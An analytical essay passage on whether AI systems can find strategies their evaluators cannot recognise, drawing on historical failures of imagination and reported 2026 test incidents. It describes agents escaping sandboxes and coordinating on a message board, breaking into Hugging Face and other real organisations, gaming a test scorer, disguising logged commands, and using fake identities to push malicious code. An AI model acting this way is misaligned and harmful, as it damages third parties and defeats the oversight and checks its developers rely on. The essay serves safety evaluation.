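There is also a historical argument that some solutions would be unrecognisable to us. Tenth-century people could not have recognised many of the twentieth century's solutions, although both had the same kind of brain, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation with nothing important left to learn. I think this argument is right but incomplete. The twentieth century had the benefit of a thousand more years of experiments, most of them done in public, and an AI system would need some way of getting a comparable lead.

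Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, makes the much stronger claim that some features of reality may be permanently beyond human science. One of his arguments is statistical. Every other species we can judge is unable to understand the physical world fully. Laplace's rule of succession says that if all n cases so far have had some feature, the chance that the next one has it is

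(n + 1) / (n + 2).

With a billion species, this rule makes it almost certain that humans are limited too. Wolpert calls the argument crude, and it is, because it treats humans as just another species. No other species has science, so they are a poor guide to the limits of ours. In any case, a strategy can be unrecognisable without being permanently beyond human understanding. For example, recognising Rowhammer required only a fact that most people hadn't yet learned.

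In very well measured domains, however, evaluators can rule out some results. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's example that no agent, however smart, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. He also cites the physicist Michael Nielsen, who argues that the laws of physics let us exclude some futures even if we can't predict the rest. Such limits are more useful for ruling out results than for ruling out methods. Thompson's circuit and Rowhammer both obeyed electromagnetic laws that physicists had known for a century. An engineer could have concluded from those laws that the circuit could not produce energy from nothing, but not that it could distinguish two tones.

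#### Can a system find them without being noticed?

A system usually has to run experiments to discover an unknown regularity before it can exploit it. Thompson's search made 250,000 attempts in plain view. Yudkowsky himself writes that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at a spectacular act, because people would notice. If an AI agent paid suppliers in thousands of strange patterns to see how the bank reacted, an auditor would probably question the payments.

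A better reasoner may need far fewer attempts. Yudkowsky points out that a bit of new information can eliminate at most half of the probability a reasoner assigns across its hypotheses. Picking out one of a million equally likely hypotheses therefore takes at least 20 yes-or-no observations, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. Real experiments usually take more because they are noisier and less well chosen. Still, 20 is far fewer than 250,000, and an agent could hide 20 unusual payments in a month of ordinary work.

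The experiments may also take place during the system's training. When developers train a model on human ratings, they try out a huge number of answers on real people and reinforce those that score well, much as Thompson did with circuits on a real chip. In item 20, Yudkowsky warns that raters make regular, predictable errors, and that a system which learns to get high ratings will learn those errors too. This could happen without anyone intending it, and without the model running any suspicious tests after its release. I therefore find psychology more worrying than physics, even though the known psychological tricks are weak.

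### Is there much room above human persuaders?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that in many real-world tasks much of the error comes from chance, and that people already perform close to the best possible level. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, unknown facts about the mind would give a system little extra power, because no strategy, recognisable or not, could do much better than a skilled human.

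The persuasion half of this now looks less secure. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A gap that large would not have been possible if skilled humans were already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be.

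Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that they made a narrower prediction. Giving to charity costs money, but most donors don't regard it as acting against their interests, and it is much harder to talk someone into betraying an employer. The result also doesn't bear on forecasting. But it weakens the general assumption that experienced human persuaders have already found most of what works.

It is less clear that the systems used anything unrecognisable. A model can beat a canvasser by recalling more facts, answering each objection promptly and never getting tired, and a person who read the conversation would understand all of that. To establish the third grade, researchers could show experienced canvassers the planned messages in advance and ask them to forecast the donations. If the experts could pick out the most effective messages, the AI's advantage would lie in writing them. If they consistently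 could not, the messages would be working in a way the experts don't know about.

### Learning what the system knows

An unrecognisable strategy can become recognisable. Arbital's eleventh-century observer could have understood the air conditioner if someone had explained pressure and temperature to him. If people could extract the relevant knowledge from an AI system before it acted, they could move its strategies from the third grade to the second or the first.

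In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether chess experts could learn new concepts from AlphaZero, a self-taught program. They looked inside its neural network for patterns of activity that distinguished the lines it preferred from inferior ones, and treated these patterns as candidate concepts. They discarded candidates that were already present in human games or that a weaker version of the network could not learn from examples. They then gave four top grandmasters chess positions that illustrated the remaining concepts and showed them AlphaZero's moves. All four improved when tested on new positions.

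This is encouraging, since the grandmasters learned something from the machine that was not in the record of human play. But four players are a small sample, and the researchers had kept only the concepts that a student could learn, so we can't tell from the study how much of AlphaZero's knowledge can't be taught. Chess is also a relatively easy case. A beginner may mistake a queen sacrifice for a blunder, but everything she needs to see why it wins follows from rules she already knows. To understand the effect of six small payments on a bank, an evaluator would need facts that are not in the rules of accounting.

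In mathematics, people can trust a proof that no living mathematician understands if a computer has checked every step. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, many with proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows, but people still have to make sure that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. They have to check the results without Lean proofs entirely themselves, and OpenAI warned that these could contain errors. A day after the release, mathematicians had not had time to go through hundreds of papers.

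Lean can do this because a theorem's assumptions are explicit, and nothing outside them can affect whether the proof is valid. An evaluator who wanted the same assurance about a payment plan would first need a complete description of the bank's software, including any undiscovered faults.

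## Failures of imagination in intelligence, war and engineering

Long before anyone tested an AI system, intelligence agencies had to list possible attacks, and aircraft designers had to list the ways a fuselage could break. Their worst surprises help explain why competent people leave out the decisive case, but they do not show how often this happens, because historians mostly study the lists that failed. An experimenter can measure omissions more directly because she knows exactly what is missing from the list.

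### A car that won't start

Engineers use a fault tree to sort the ways a system can fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed students a tree of reasons a car might fail to start. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems and vandalism), each listing more specific causes, and a seventh called "all other problems". The students estimated each branch's share of failures.

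Other groups saw a tree with three of the named branches missing. A flat battery could still keep a car from starting, so if the battery branch was missing, people should have moved those cases to "all other problems", but they didn't move most of them there.

| Branches removed | Share that "all other problems" should have had | Share it got |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.8% |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 46.8% | 14.0% |
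| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |

The middle column adds the 7.8% to the share that students with the full tree gave to the missing branches. In the second row, that share was 39 percentage points. Students who saw the tree without those branches put only about six of those points under "all other problems" and spread the rest over the branches they could still see.

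Garage mechanics also fell short on this task. When three branches were missing, they raised their "all other" share by only about half as much as they should have. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches.

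Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the shortfall. People may not think of causes the tree doesn't show (availability). They may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and put it under one that is still there (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Evaluators could address availability by asking colleagues to write their own lists before seeing the official one, but clearer definitions would help more with ambiguity.

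Everyone in these experiments had presumably heard of flat batteries, so the students and mechanics were underrating causes they already knew. An evaluator who forgot to list changes to the supplier's record in the finance test would probably make the same mistake and feel that her list was nearly complete. That feeling is poor evidence that few threats are missing. She can't use the experiments to estimate how many threats a real list lacks, though, because the experimenters chose how many branches to remove.

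### Aircraft as weapons

On 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, found failures of imagination, policy, capability and management, and put imagination first. It called for "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination" in *Foresight—and Hindsight*, the chapter of its report that draws the lessons.

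The same chapter shows that officials had already imagined such an attack. In 1995 an accomplice in a plot to bomb airliners told the Philippine police that he had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In August 1998 American intelligence heard that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center, though nobody could confirm it. That year Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists loaded a Learjet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need the president's permission to act, and there was no procedure for getting it. The exercise ended without a clear solution.

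In August 1999 the Federal Aviation Administration's intelligence office listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the main forms an al-Qaeda hijacking could take. It judged this unlikely because it believed al-Qaeda's main aim was to bargain for the release of prisoners, and a suicide attack would leave no chance to do so. The forecast was sensible given that aim, but the office was wrong about what al-Qaeda wanted, and a longer list of scenarios would not have corrected that mistake.

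While planning an exercise mainly about a war in Korea, NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, considered including a scenario in which a hijacked airliner from overseas hit the Pentagon. The planners dropped the idea early on, partly because it seemed unrealistic and partly because it would distract from the war.

The organisational failure came after the scenarios had been imagined. Since Pearl Harbor, American analysts had developed a method for avoiding surprise attacks: imagine how an enemy might attack, identify the signs of preparation, look for those signs, and prepare defences against the most dangerous possibilities. According to the 9/11 Commission, the CIA's Counterterrorist Center did none of this for attacks using aircraft. If it had taken the enemy's point of view, it would soon have seen that the hard part was finding a suicide attacker who could fly a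 large jet. Flight training would then have been an obvious sign to look for. In July 2001 an FBI agent reported that possible terrorists were taking flight lessons in Arizona, and in August the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. The CIA's leaders received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it led to no warning. The Commission concluded that nobody had really tried the method, so it had not failed.

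That conclusion benefits from hindsight, as the Commission acknowledges elsewhere. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one theory among tens of thousands of reported threats, and probably more. Analysts working through them in 2001 would have listed warning signs for many attacks that never came. But the signs of this attack were few and specific, and the FBI already had some of them. A routine for following up imagined attacks would have given someone a reason to connect those signs, while imagining more attacks without one would only have added to the threats analysts had to review.

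### Signals at Pearl Harbor

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study of why a government with good intelligence can still be surprised. By late November 1941 American officials knew that Japan was going to attack somewhere, and they thought Southeast Asia was the most likely target. Intercepted messages suggested that Japan was interested in Hawaii, but they were mixed with a lot of material that pointed to other targets or to none. Wohlstetter called the useful messages signals and the rest noise, and argued that the two are easy to separate only afterwards. The 9/11 Commission quotes her remark that before the event a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings".

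In March 1941 the commanders of army and navy aviation in Hawaii, Frederick Martin and Patrick Bellinger, wrote that the most likely and most dangerous form of attack on Oahu was an air raid from carriers, perhaps at dawn. On 7 December Japanese carriers attacked Pearl Harbor in almost exactly this way.

In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, argued that planners confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. A possibility they have not examined closely looks strange to them, so it seems unlikely, which gives them a reason not to examine it. This describes NORAD's planners in the years before 2001 very well. It fits Hawaii less well, since Martin and Bellinger had examined the raid and thought it likely. The local forces instead failed to act on their own forecast, for instance by flying the daily long-range patrols it called for.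 They had too few aircraft and crews to do so for long, and nobody told them when the danger had become urgent.

### A fleet brought back into play

In the summer of 2002 the American military held Millennium Challenge, a war game set in 2007, to test a new way of fighting called rapid decisive operations. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, a fictional enemy in the Gulf. According to the National Security Archive (2024), the exercise cost $250 million, and Red defeated the American ("Blue") battle group in ten minutes by attacking from commercial ships and using other unconventional means.

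According to Van Riper's own account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience then judged the damage from the simulated missile hits, but the exercise controllers recorded only four ships destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper writes that they had worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise". A software flaw had kept some of Blue's defensive missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft, but when the naval officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile from his assessment, only one more ship survived.

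The organisers also restricted Red in other ways. It could not lay mines or fire on American ships before the official start, nor could it begin any significant attack at night. Blue's anti-missile defences fired 67 more interceptors than would have existed at the time even if deliveries had begun a year early. On 29 July the exercise director began giving orders directly to Red's forces, bypassing Van Riper. From then on, he wrote, Blue no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive enemy".

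Van Riper had an interest in showing that his side had been unfairly denied a win, but his account is fairly balanced. He rates several of the restrictions as minor and gives the organisers' reasons for many of them. Some of these reasons were good, such as having too few staff to run the game around the clock and needing the simulation to match events involving real troops. It was also reasonable to bring the ships back so that everyone could practise the later stages, much as a chess coach lets a pupil take back a losing move, but the result should not then be recorded as a win.

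Here the organisers seem to have made the result harder to use even before the first missile was fired. Their analysis plan defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept, and did not include abandoning it. A safety team can make the same mistake with an AI model. If it repairs the scenario after an embarrassing failure, reruns it and reports only the second result, it discards the test's most useful finding.

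### The tests that a fuselage passed

None of these surprises depended on facts that experts lacked, but the sociologist John Downer looked for one that did. On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 flying between Hawaiian islands, lost an eighteen-foot section of fuselage at 24,000 feet. The pilots landed the plane, but a flight attendant had been swept out and died.

The 737's designers had expected the metal skin to crack as it aged, and divided it into small panels bordered by reinforcing strips called tear straps. If the skin tore, the straps would redirect the crack so that a single panel flapped open and let the pressure out safely. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) recounts that Boeing tested this thoroughly. Engineers drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section to imitate a broken engine blade, and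 the skin flapped open as planned. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number they expected in an aircraft's working life, without producing a major crack.

The aircraft that failed differed from the one in the laboratory. It was 19 years old and had always operated in warm, salty air. The glue between its metal sheets had bonded badly, which let salt water seep in, corrode the metal and strain the rivets. Tiny cracks formed around the rivet holes. Engineers knew that such cracks occurred but believed they grew too slowly to reach 40 inches between inspections. On Flight 243, many small cracks along one row of rivets suddenly joined into one long crack, which the tear straps could not contain.

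Boeing's tests could not reveal the mistake because the engineers designed the tests using the same theory of metal fatigue. They believed that the number of flights mattered most, so they repeated the pressure cycle but left out salt, aging and bad glue. Downer calls the result an epistemic accident, meaning one that happens because a technical assumption proves false even though people had good reasons to hold it.

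He contrasts this with the "normal accidents" described by the sociologist Charles Perrow, in which several trivial faults happen to combine in a complicated system. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for example, the faults included a blocked filter, closed valves and a hidden warning light. That combination will probably never recur, and engineers learned almost nothing new about valves from it. An epistemic accident is likely to recur until someone finds the false assumption behind it, but engineers learn a great deal from finding it. In 1954, for instance, metal fatigue brought down two de Havilland Comet airliners within four months, and investigators found the cause only after the second crash.

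Downer's claim that Flight 243 was unavoidable goes further than the evidence. The official investigators blamed the airline's maintenance. Aloha replied that it had followed all the regulations, and Downer notes that the airline seems to have suffered few if any penalties. But the industry knew that some early 737s had badly bonded skins that tended to crack, and a sceptical engineer might have asked for a test on an old, corroded aircraft. The strong version of Downer's argument rests on a philosophical view about the limits of all technical knowledge, which the accident can't establish. The accident does show that thorough tests can repeat a designer's mistake 150,000 times without exposing it.

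Downer argues that epistemic accidents are more likely where engineers go beyond established theory and experience, which makes them a greater concern for new technologies. Airliners became extremely reliable partly because manufacturers changed their designs slowly and learned from decades of crashes. AI developers replace their models within months, so some of what they learn from one model's failures may not apply to the next.

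### Theories nobody had thought of

Scientists face a similar difficulty when they accept a theory because it has beaten every rival. The philosopher Kyle Stanford, in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), points out that this is safe only if the true theory, or something close to it, was among the rivals. He argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of their day supported just as well and that later scientists came to accept. Darwin, for instance, supposed that the organs of a parent's body shed tiny particles that shape the same organs in the child. He did not seriously consider that parent and child might resemble each other because both had grown from the same inherited material. Stanford concludes that today's most fundamental theories probably have serious rivals that nobody has thought of.

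Michael Devitt, another philosopher, replies that scientists' instruments and methods have improved so much that the failures of the nineteenth century are a poor guide to the present. Stanford has answered that modern science may be worse placed in one respect, because grant committees and peer review favour cautious work over unfamiliar ideas.

An evaluator also reasons by elimination if she lists every way around the payment rule, finds that the model takes none of them and concludes that it will respect the rule. Devitt's reply would help her only if methods of finding ways around the rule improved at least as fast as the models did. Unlike nature, which does not change its laws when scientists rule out a theory, a model that finds one way closed can look for another.

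### How far the comparison goes

The cases fall into different grades of strategy, depending on whether the people responsible had the idea and could recognise the danger.

| Case | Closest grade | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| September 11 | Unpredicted for the aviation and air defence officials who had considered it | A correct view of al-Qaeda's aims, and someone to follow up the scenario |
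| Pearl Harbor | Unpredicted in Washington, predicted by some officers in Hawaii | A clear warning and enough aircraft to act on it |
| Fault trees with missing branches | Close to unconceived, though people knew the causes | A reminder |
| Millennium Challenge | None, once Red had carried out the attack | Willingness to accept the result |
| Flight 243 | Unrecognisable under the theory of the time | Knowledge of how small cracks join up |
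| Darwin's theory of heredity | Unconceived | The rival theory |

The most famous failures of imagination were mostly failures to believe or act on something that people had imagined. This is mildly encouraging for AI testing, because organisations can correct such failures without getting better at imagining. They can give someone the job of following up unlikely scenarios, and can decide before a test what result would make them stop. But the sample is biased towards this pattern, because investigators search the files after a disaster for anyone who foresaw it, and an agency that produces thousands of scenarios will nearly always have one that fits.

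The comparison with AI is weakest on the opponent's ability. The September 11 hijackers and the Japanese navy were people who had no more insight into aircraft or carriers than the people they attacked. Any experienced officer could also understand Van Riper's unconventional attacks. An American analyst could therefore have put himself in al-Qaeda's place and found much the same plan, which is why the Commission could recommend red teams with some confidence. A human red team can stand in less well for an AI system that finds options the team would miss. If defenders were surprised this often by their equals, they would presumably do worse against a more capable opponent, but we can't estimate from these cases how much worse.

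Flight 243 is closer to the AI case in one way, because the danger came from something the engineers did not know. But corrosion exposed the gap in Boeing's tests by chance, after 19 years, whereas a capable AI system might search for such a gap directly.

Evaluators of AI systems can at least rerun the system they are worried about to see what else it might try, whereas nobody could return al-Qaeda's planners to the start of 1999 and do the same.

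## What AI agents did in 2026 that their testers had not planned for

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real companies or real people during a test. An agent here is a model that works on a task over many steps with tools such as a command line. All of these agents were taking cybersecurity tests that required them to break into a practice system and bring back a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. The testers wanted to measure the most the models could do, so they had switched off the filters that normally stop a model from hacking. The attacks also gave the testers some evidence of what the models tend to do, which the tests were not designed to measure.

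### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and could install software only through a package service that OpenAI ran on its own network. The testers wrongly assumed that this service would give the agents only software and that agents in separate sandboxes would work alone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some tasks turned out to be impossible.

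On 8 July, agents that were stuck began leaving messages for one another in the package service. They also used it to get onto the internet. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents had used this message board by 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, in which agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and copied some private data. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a few ran on its GPT-5.6 Sol.

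The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that they were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets, but METR found that within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any of their tasks. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the flags they already had would have passed.

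OpenAI still says that looking up solutions online was a primary driver of the incident, although it agrees that many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag. METR's reading better explains why they continued. On that reading, a tester who expected agents to steal the answers might have locked the answers away, but the attack would still have happened.

Some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own task. A few read the board, wrote that the attack was unethical and left. But METR counted 533 agents that were already established on the board when the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack.

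OpenAI's staff had seen early signs of this. In late May, a team noticed an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the package service as a message board. OpenAI says the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. After an outage in early July, the security team found that agents had taken control of the service. The team rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the board, and testing resumed on 7 July. The people leading that response did not realise what the board meant, and by 8 July the agents had a new one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the same history as a series of warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

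Hugging Face detected the intruders itself. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI raised its own alarm on 19 July over activity inside its network, and its staff connected that activity to Hugging Face the next day, nine days after the agents had first got in.

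The attack combined several strategies, which belong to different grades:

| What the agents did | Grade for OpenAI's testers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the internet from a sandbox | Unpredicted | OpenAI had built controls against this |
| Turned the package service into a message board | Unconceived in May, at most unpredicted by July | OpenAI's description of its controls does not mention this risk, but some staff had since seen it |
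| Used unknown flaws in the package service and in Hugging Face's software | Close to unrecognisable | A tester who trusted the software would have expected these steps to fail |
| Attacked another company to learn about a scorer | Probably unconceived | The agents had a false belief about how OpenAI scored the test |

The unknown flaws resemble the hidden fault in the bank's software in the finance test. But an engineer who read the agents' whole plan would have seen that they meant to break into another company, and would have objected whether or not she thought they could do it, whereas she would have seen nothing to object to in the six small payments. She could also have tried the doubtful steps of the attack herself. The attack as a whole was therefore unconceived, although nobody at OpenAI could have foreseen that some of its steps would succeed.

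### Three companies that were supposed to be imaginary

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the logs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models were working in an environment connected to Irregular, an outside testing firm, and were thought to be sealed off from the internet. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left that environment online.

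The earliest incident took place in April, about three months before anyone at Anthropic knew. CyberScoop reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion until Anthropic told them. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that were involved, four of them against the same organisation, according to figures quoted by Willison (2026). Those six should be compared with the runs that had a live connection and a real target within reach, which were presumably far fewer than 141,006.

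The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. According to CyberScoop, Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were live and carried on. Mythos 5 also noticed signs of the open internet but concluded that it was in a simulation, citing a system date in 2026 as proof. It mistook the real world for a test, which is the reverse of evaluation awareness. The newest of the three, an unreleased research model, stopped.

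This case is *unpredicted*, and it gives very little support to the argument about unimaginable strategies. The exercise was to break into computers. Checking whether the environment was online would have been enough to prevent the harm, and nobody needed to imagine a new strategy to do that.

Anthropic later put two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, into a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at rates that Anthropic calls concerning. They took those actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the result is weak evidence of what they would have done on a live network.

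### Strangers on the internet

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download the tools that a capable human attacker would use. In late July, it was comparing two practice networks by running seven models on them in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

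In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm, though it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

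Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (calculated by subtraction). This is not a reliable rate because the runs affected one another. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them.

AISI had assumed that the agents would use the internet for tools and leave people alone. It had not told them to avoid deceiving anyone, because it was not clear that trained models needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look unsolvable by permitted means, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

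The activity began on 25 July. Three days later, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network and stopped every run within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, since nobody was watching the agents as they worked.

This strategy was also *unpredicted*. People often commit fraud with fake identities, and AISI writes that researchers had discussed this kind of deception in theory. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, then failed to revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. It "did not anticipate" that an agent would use that access against real people.

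### A test made from the July attack

In September AISI published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), which describes a test for this behaviour. The researchers had an AI model write 100 scenarios in which an agent faces a hard hacking challenge, has failed so far and happens to have internet access. Another model, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, simulated the replies of computers, websites and people, so nothing the agent did could reach a real system. The researchers ran each scenario five times and again switched off the filters against hacking.

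GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6%, and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never did. Many runs ended while the agent was still trying unsuccessfully to open a fake account, so the rates might have been higher if the runs had been longer.

In the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most often in early trials, it completed the attack in 26 of 50 runs. That fell to 4 of 49 when the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always got an automated reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission.

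Astra often reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes gave that as a reason to attack. Souly and colleagues think this may explain part of the rise from 6% to 29%, but they also suspect it was sometimes an excuse. In one run, Astra declared a 64-character string fake, claiming it was one character too short.

The test did find some behaviour that the July incident had not shown, such as Astra using fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Building a test around a known strategy can therefore uncover similar strategies, but it is much less likely to uncover unrelated ones, because the researchers wrote scenarios to provoke one kind of attack and looked for that kind when judging the results. They tried a limited number of scenarios and say they are "very unlikely to have discovered all forms of relevant undesirable behaviour". Because they designed every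 scenario to provoke an attack, the 29% is not an estimate of how often Astra would behave this way in ordinary work.

### Would the public versions have done it?

All three organisations say they ran the models in conditions that ordinary users never encounter. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. It also reran its production review system on records of the attack and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

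This is a good reason not to read the July rates as forecasts for public products. But even after a hundredfold drop, a heavily used model could still misbehave many times. If a model misbehaved in one run in ten without safeguards, it would still do so in one in a thousand with them, or 100 times in every 100,000 runs. OpenAI also measured the drop on a kind of misconduct it already knew about, so the figure can't show how well the safeguards would work against a strategy nobody had seen.

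The model broke into Hugging Face, which was not one of its users, during a test before any public release. AISI similarly concludes that agents can do harm in research settings without any member of the public misusing them. In a statement quoted by PBS, Anthropic defended testing unreleased models because developers don't yet know what they can do. That is true, but it also makes it hard to decide how tightly to contain the tests. Whether a model that cheats on a hacking test would also misbehave in other work is a separate question.

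### The routes that investigators understood

In each case, competent testers failed to foresee what their agents would do. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) explains why this happens. Unlike ordinary software, an agent that fails can redesign its approach and try again before the test is over, so it can keep searching for any route that works. In ExploitGym, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents with no legitimate way to finish these tasks looked for other ways.

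Investigators could, however, explain every route afterward. Exposed passwords, software flaws, fake identities and notes left in a shared folder are all familiar to security specialists. That fits what lc had reported about models in April. Several of the failures look more like September 11 than Flight 243, because people had seen warning signs and no one followed them up.

We can't conclude from the recorded incidents that unrecognisable strategies are rare, because an incident is recorded only if someone notices it and understands it well enough to call it misconduct. Unrecognisable strategies are the least likely to meet that condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents used 20 recognisable strategies and 20 unrecognisable ones in a year, and that investigators had a 50% chance of catching each recognisable strategy but only a 2% chance of catching each unrecognisable one.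 They would expect to record ten recognisable strategies, and the chance that they would record no unrecognisable ones is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, even though half of the strategies used were unrecognisable.

This argument has a limit, because investigators can notice damage without knowing what caused it, as a bank can notice missing money. If agents had been using unrecognisable strategies to cause large and visible harm, the record would probably contain some unexplained disasters, and these reports contain none. METR does report that a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July for reasons it could not establish, but the cause was probably mundane. The absence of unexplained disasters is some evidence that agents were not causing large, visible harm in ways nobody understands, but it does not rule out strategies whose effects went unnoticed.

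Evaluators can miss even strategies they would understand if an agent hides them well enough. The ExploitGym agents found a way to make their logs show one command while they ran another, and METR found clear signs of this in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. According to their written reasoning, the agents did this to fool the automated scorer, not human readers. The examples METR caught were small, obvious trials. METR could not rule out better-hidden ones because it had to leave most of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and these had missed some cases the investigators knew about.

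The searches that followed were also more likely to find familiar behaviour than new behaviour. Anthropic searched its logs because OpenAI had publicly described what to look for. OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to improve its monitors' ability to detect the same kinds of behaviour, but warned that future incidents "may not resemble this one".

All of these cases come from cybersecurity tests, where security teams watch the network and an intruder may set off an alarm at another company. An agent that slanted its advice to a finance department would not set off such an alarm.

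## Estimating how much has not been tested

Carmakers have to decide whether an automated car is safe even though nobody can list every situation it will meet. For instance, low sun may blind a camera just as a cyclist turns across the road. The camera is working as its designers intended, but its design is inadequate for that situation.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which engineers usually call ISO 21448, deals with hazards of this kind. They arise because a specification left something out or because a component doesn't perform well enough. Engineers who follow the standard divide scenarios into four areas, depending on whether anyone has identified the scenario and whether the car handles it safely. Scenarios for the finance test would divide in the same way:

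| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A bill below the 10,000-dollar limit | An urgent bill above the limit, which the model has split in some runs |
| Unknown | A bill in a currency nobody tried, which the model would handle correctly | A supplier who would agree to replace one large bill with two small ones |

In its draft of the standard, ISO numbered the unknown unsafe scenarios Area 3 and gave them their own chapter. Ansys, which sells simulation software, describes the priority as discovering unknown hazardous scenarios. Engineers can then improve the car until it handles them. itemis, another software company, warns that a second camera of the same type doesn't help with this, because it has the same weakness as the first.

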